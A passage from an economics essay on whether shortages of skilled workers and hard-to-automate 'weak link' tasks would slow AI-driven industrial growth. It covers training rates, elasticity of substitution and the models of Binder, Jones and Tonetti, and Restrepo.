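Output approaches the lower ceilings quickly. At 0.3, expanding the automated tasks tenfold with the same skilled workforce raises output 3.5-fold, which is so close to the ceiling that more machines would add almost nothing. In every row, doubling the number of people who can do the remaining tasks doubles the ceiling.

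Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because those freed from the other tasks could do the remaining ones. This matches the top right-hand figure in the table. The arithmetic is correct and even cautious, since it assumes producers can't reduce the human work needed for each unit of output. But the result holds only if the freed workers can do the remaining tasks. If those tasks are skilled and the freed workers haven't learned them, the figure to the left applies and growth stops immediately.

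Economists who expect slower growth also make the generous assumption that workers can move freely between tasks. Aghion and colleagues' model spreads all labour evenly over the tasks machines cannot do, and Jones and Tonetti's model allows the same freedom of movement. Neither includes the years it takes an accountant to become a toolmaker. The best argument for ignoring those years is Moravec's paradox, which Jones and Tonetti describe. Tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa, so the last human tasks might be ones that most adults can learn in days, such as sorting tangled parts. Toolmaking fits this argument less well because it requires both dexterity, which is hard to automate, and judgement that takes people years to acquire.

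### Whether training could keep up

Suppose each expert trains two people over four years, after which all three teach. The skilled workforce triples every four years, so after t years it has grown by a factor of

3^(t/4)

and takes about 11 years to grow 20-fold. If each expert could take only one trainee at a time, it would take about 17 years. Four years is close to the length of a toolmaking apprenticeship.

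An eleven-year training schedule may not be too slow, because it would nearly keep pace with the growth described in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*. Binder calculates that an automated economy would quadruple its energy production in 6.6 years if it invested up to half its output and new capital took half a year to become useful. If it then doubled every 20 months, Binder's figure for an economy that reinvests half its output, it would reach 20 times its original size after roughly ten and a half years.

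The skilled workforce would fall behind in Binder's faster scenario, in which plants run around the clock, people consume no more than they do now and new factories work immediately. Energy production then grows eightfold in 4.9 years, while the skilled workforce would grow less than fourfold. If the ratio of skilled workers to capacity is fixed, about half the new capacity would lack the skilled workers it needs.

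The training schedule also rests on optimistic assumptions about teaching. If teaching takes a quarter of each expert's time, skilled work falls by a quarter at first, and so does output in the fixed-proportions case. In a workforce that triples every four years, two-thirds of the workers are also beginners from the latest round of training. If a product takes ten skilled tasks, and experienced workers have a q of 0.99 while new ones have 0.9, Kremer's formula gives an average of 90 percent of full value for experienced workers' products and 35 percent for new workers' products. A factory could reduce the loss by giving new workers the early tasks, where mistakes cost less.

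Binder's claim is therefore plausible over ten or fifteen years but weak for the first few. A shortage of trained workers could appear during the first doubling, long before the supply of freed workers would run out, which would happen only after 20-fold growth.

### How firmly the limit binds

Higher pay could bring back retired workers and move others to more valuable jobs before the first apprentices finish training. If only a quarter of toolmakers worked on the machines that growth depended on most, moving the rest to those machines would quadruple that work without training anyone, though their previous customers would have to go without toolmakers.

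AI can also free part of a skilled worker's day. In *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026), workers shift their time from automated tasks to the remaining ones, which they then do better. A machinist who spends 60 percent of the day on planning and paperwork would have two and a half times as many hours at the machine if AI took over that work. Employers could make this change much faster than they could train another machinist. Gans and Goldfarb also find that automating one task changes the return from automating others, so a firm may do best to automate several at once. Progress could then come in jumps, with little change until a whole group of tasks can be automated.

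Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes a related criticism of Jones and Tonetti. In their model, new ideas improve every task in a fixed pattern, but companies would have a strong incentive to aim research at whatever was holding them back. Machines might also make people better at the scarce tasks without replacing them. Ford's redrawing of the Merlin engine is an example of work aimed at a shortage, though it was slow and itself needed skilled people.

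The evidence on σ is consistent with redesign being slow. After the earthquake and tsunami in March 2011 cut off supplies from Japan, the American factories of Japanese companies reduced output about as much as their imports fell, which suggests almost no substitution within a few months. For substitution between labour and capital over longer periods, Jones and Tonetti cite estimates mostly between 0.3 and 0.7. They treat these as upper limits for σ because some of the measured substitution comes from automating further tasks. They also note that computers' share of income in American business fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent, although computing power grew enormously. One would expect this fall if cheap computing could not replace other inputs, but the figures come from a 2024 release and miss most of the recent spending on AI data centres.

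Nakano (2021) reaches a different result for Japan, estimating an overall elasticity of substitution above one across 100 industries. In that case, no single shortage would cap output. But these estimates cover only what industries buy from one another. A manufacturer that can replace steel with plastic may still need someone to set up the moulding machine.

Shortages in several trades are worse than a shortage in one. If a new plant needs toolmakers, pipe welders and start-up engineers in fixed proportions, tripling the first two groups achieves nothing until the third grows as well. Shortages also raise costs in other industries. Charles Jones's earlier paper *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* notes that goods bought from other firms account for about half of revenue. A cost increase in every industry therefore raises costs again for its customers, then for theirs, and the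 total effect is about twice the direct one. A shortage in machine tools is especially harmful because many other industries need them to expand.

### How soon the last tasks disappear

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) gives the strongest reason to expect a slow start, which is that growth speeds up only once AI has automated the vast majority of weak links. In the worked example with a σ of one half and no retraining, making half of all tasks unlimited only doubles output. Output can rise at most tenfold when 90 percent of tasks are unlimited, 20-fold at 95 percent, and a hundredfold at 99 percent.

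Jones and Tonetti find some support for this in American history. They estimate that the share of tasks done by machines rose from a third in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023, and that private business would have lost 87 percent of its productivity growth if machines had kept improving but had never taken on new tasks. The estimate is fragile because it relies on ChatGPT to classify which tasks were automated and when. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

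Their forecasts depend even more on the pace of automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent above its old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) accepts much of this reasoning but predicts at least 30 percent growth by 2040, because its author expects automation sooner.

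The best reply from those who expect fast growth is that no weak link has to be permanent. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI can do all economically valuable work given enough computing power, and concludes that the economy will eventually automate every task that would otherwise hold back growth. This result doesn't depend on retraining, because each group of workers in Restrepo's slides can do only its own kind of work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes one assumption and reaches the opposite conclusion. If even one essential physical task is impossible to automate, people remain necessary however much computing power there is. If computing power is limited, people also remain necessary when automating such a task would take too much of it.

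There is little reason to think that any task in a machine shop is impossible to automate, so Restrepo's conclusion seems more likely in the long run. But it gives no date, and Binder's expectation that the last tasks will be automated by the time the economy has grown 20-fold depends on the timing. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) model AI that improves by collecting data, and find that the last part of automation is always slow, even when automation eventually becomes complete. The share of tasks left to people shrinks as a power of time. For instance, if it halved whenever the elapsed time doubled, a share of 10 percent after 20 years would take another 20 years to reach 5 percent, while the skilled workforce would double in two and a half years on the training schedule above.
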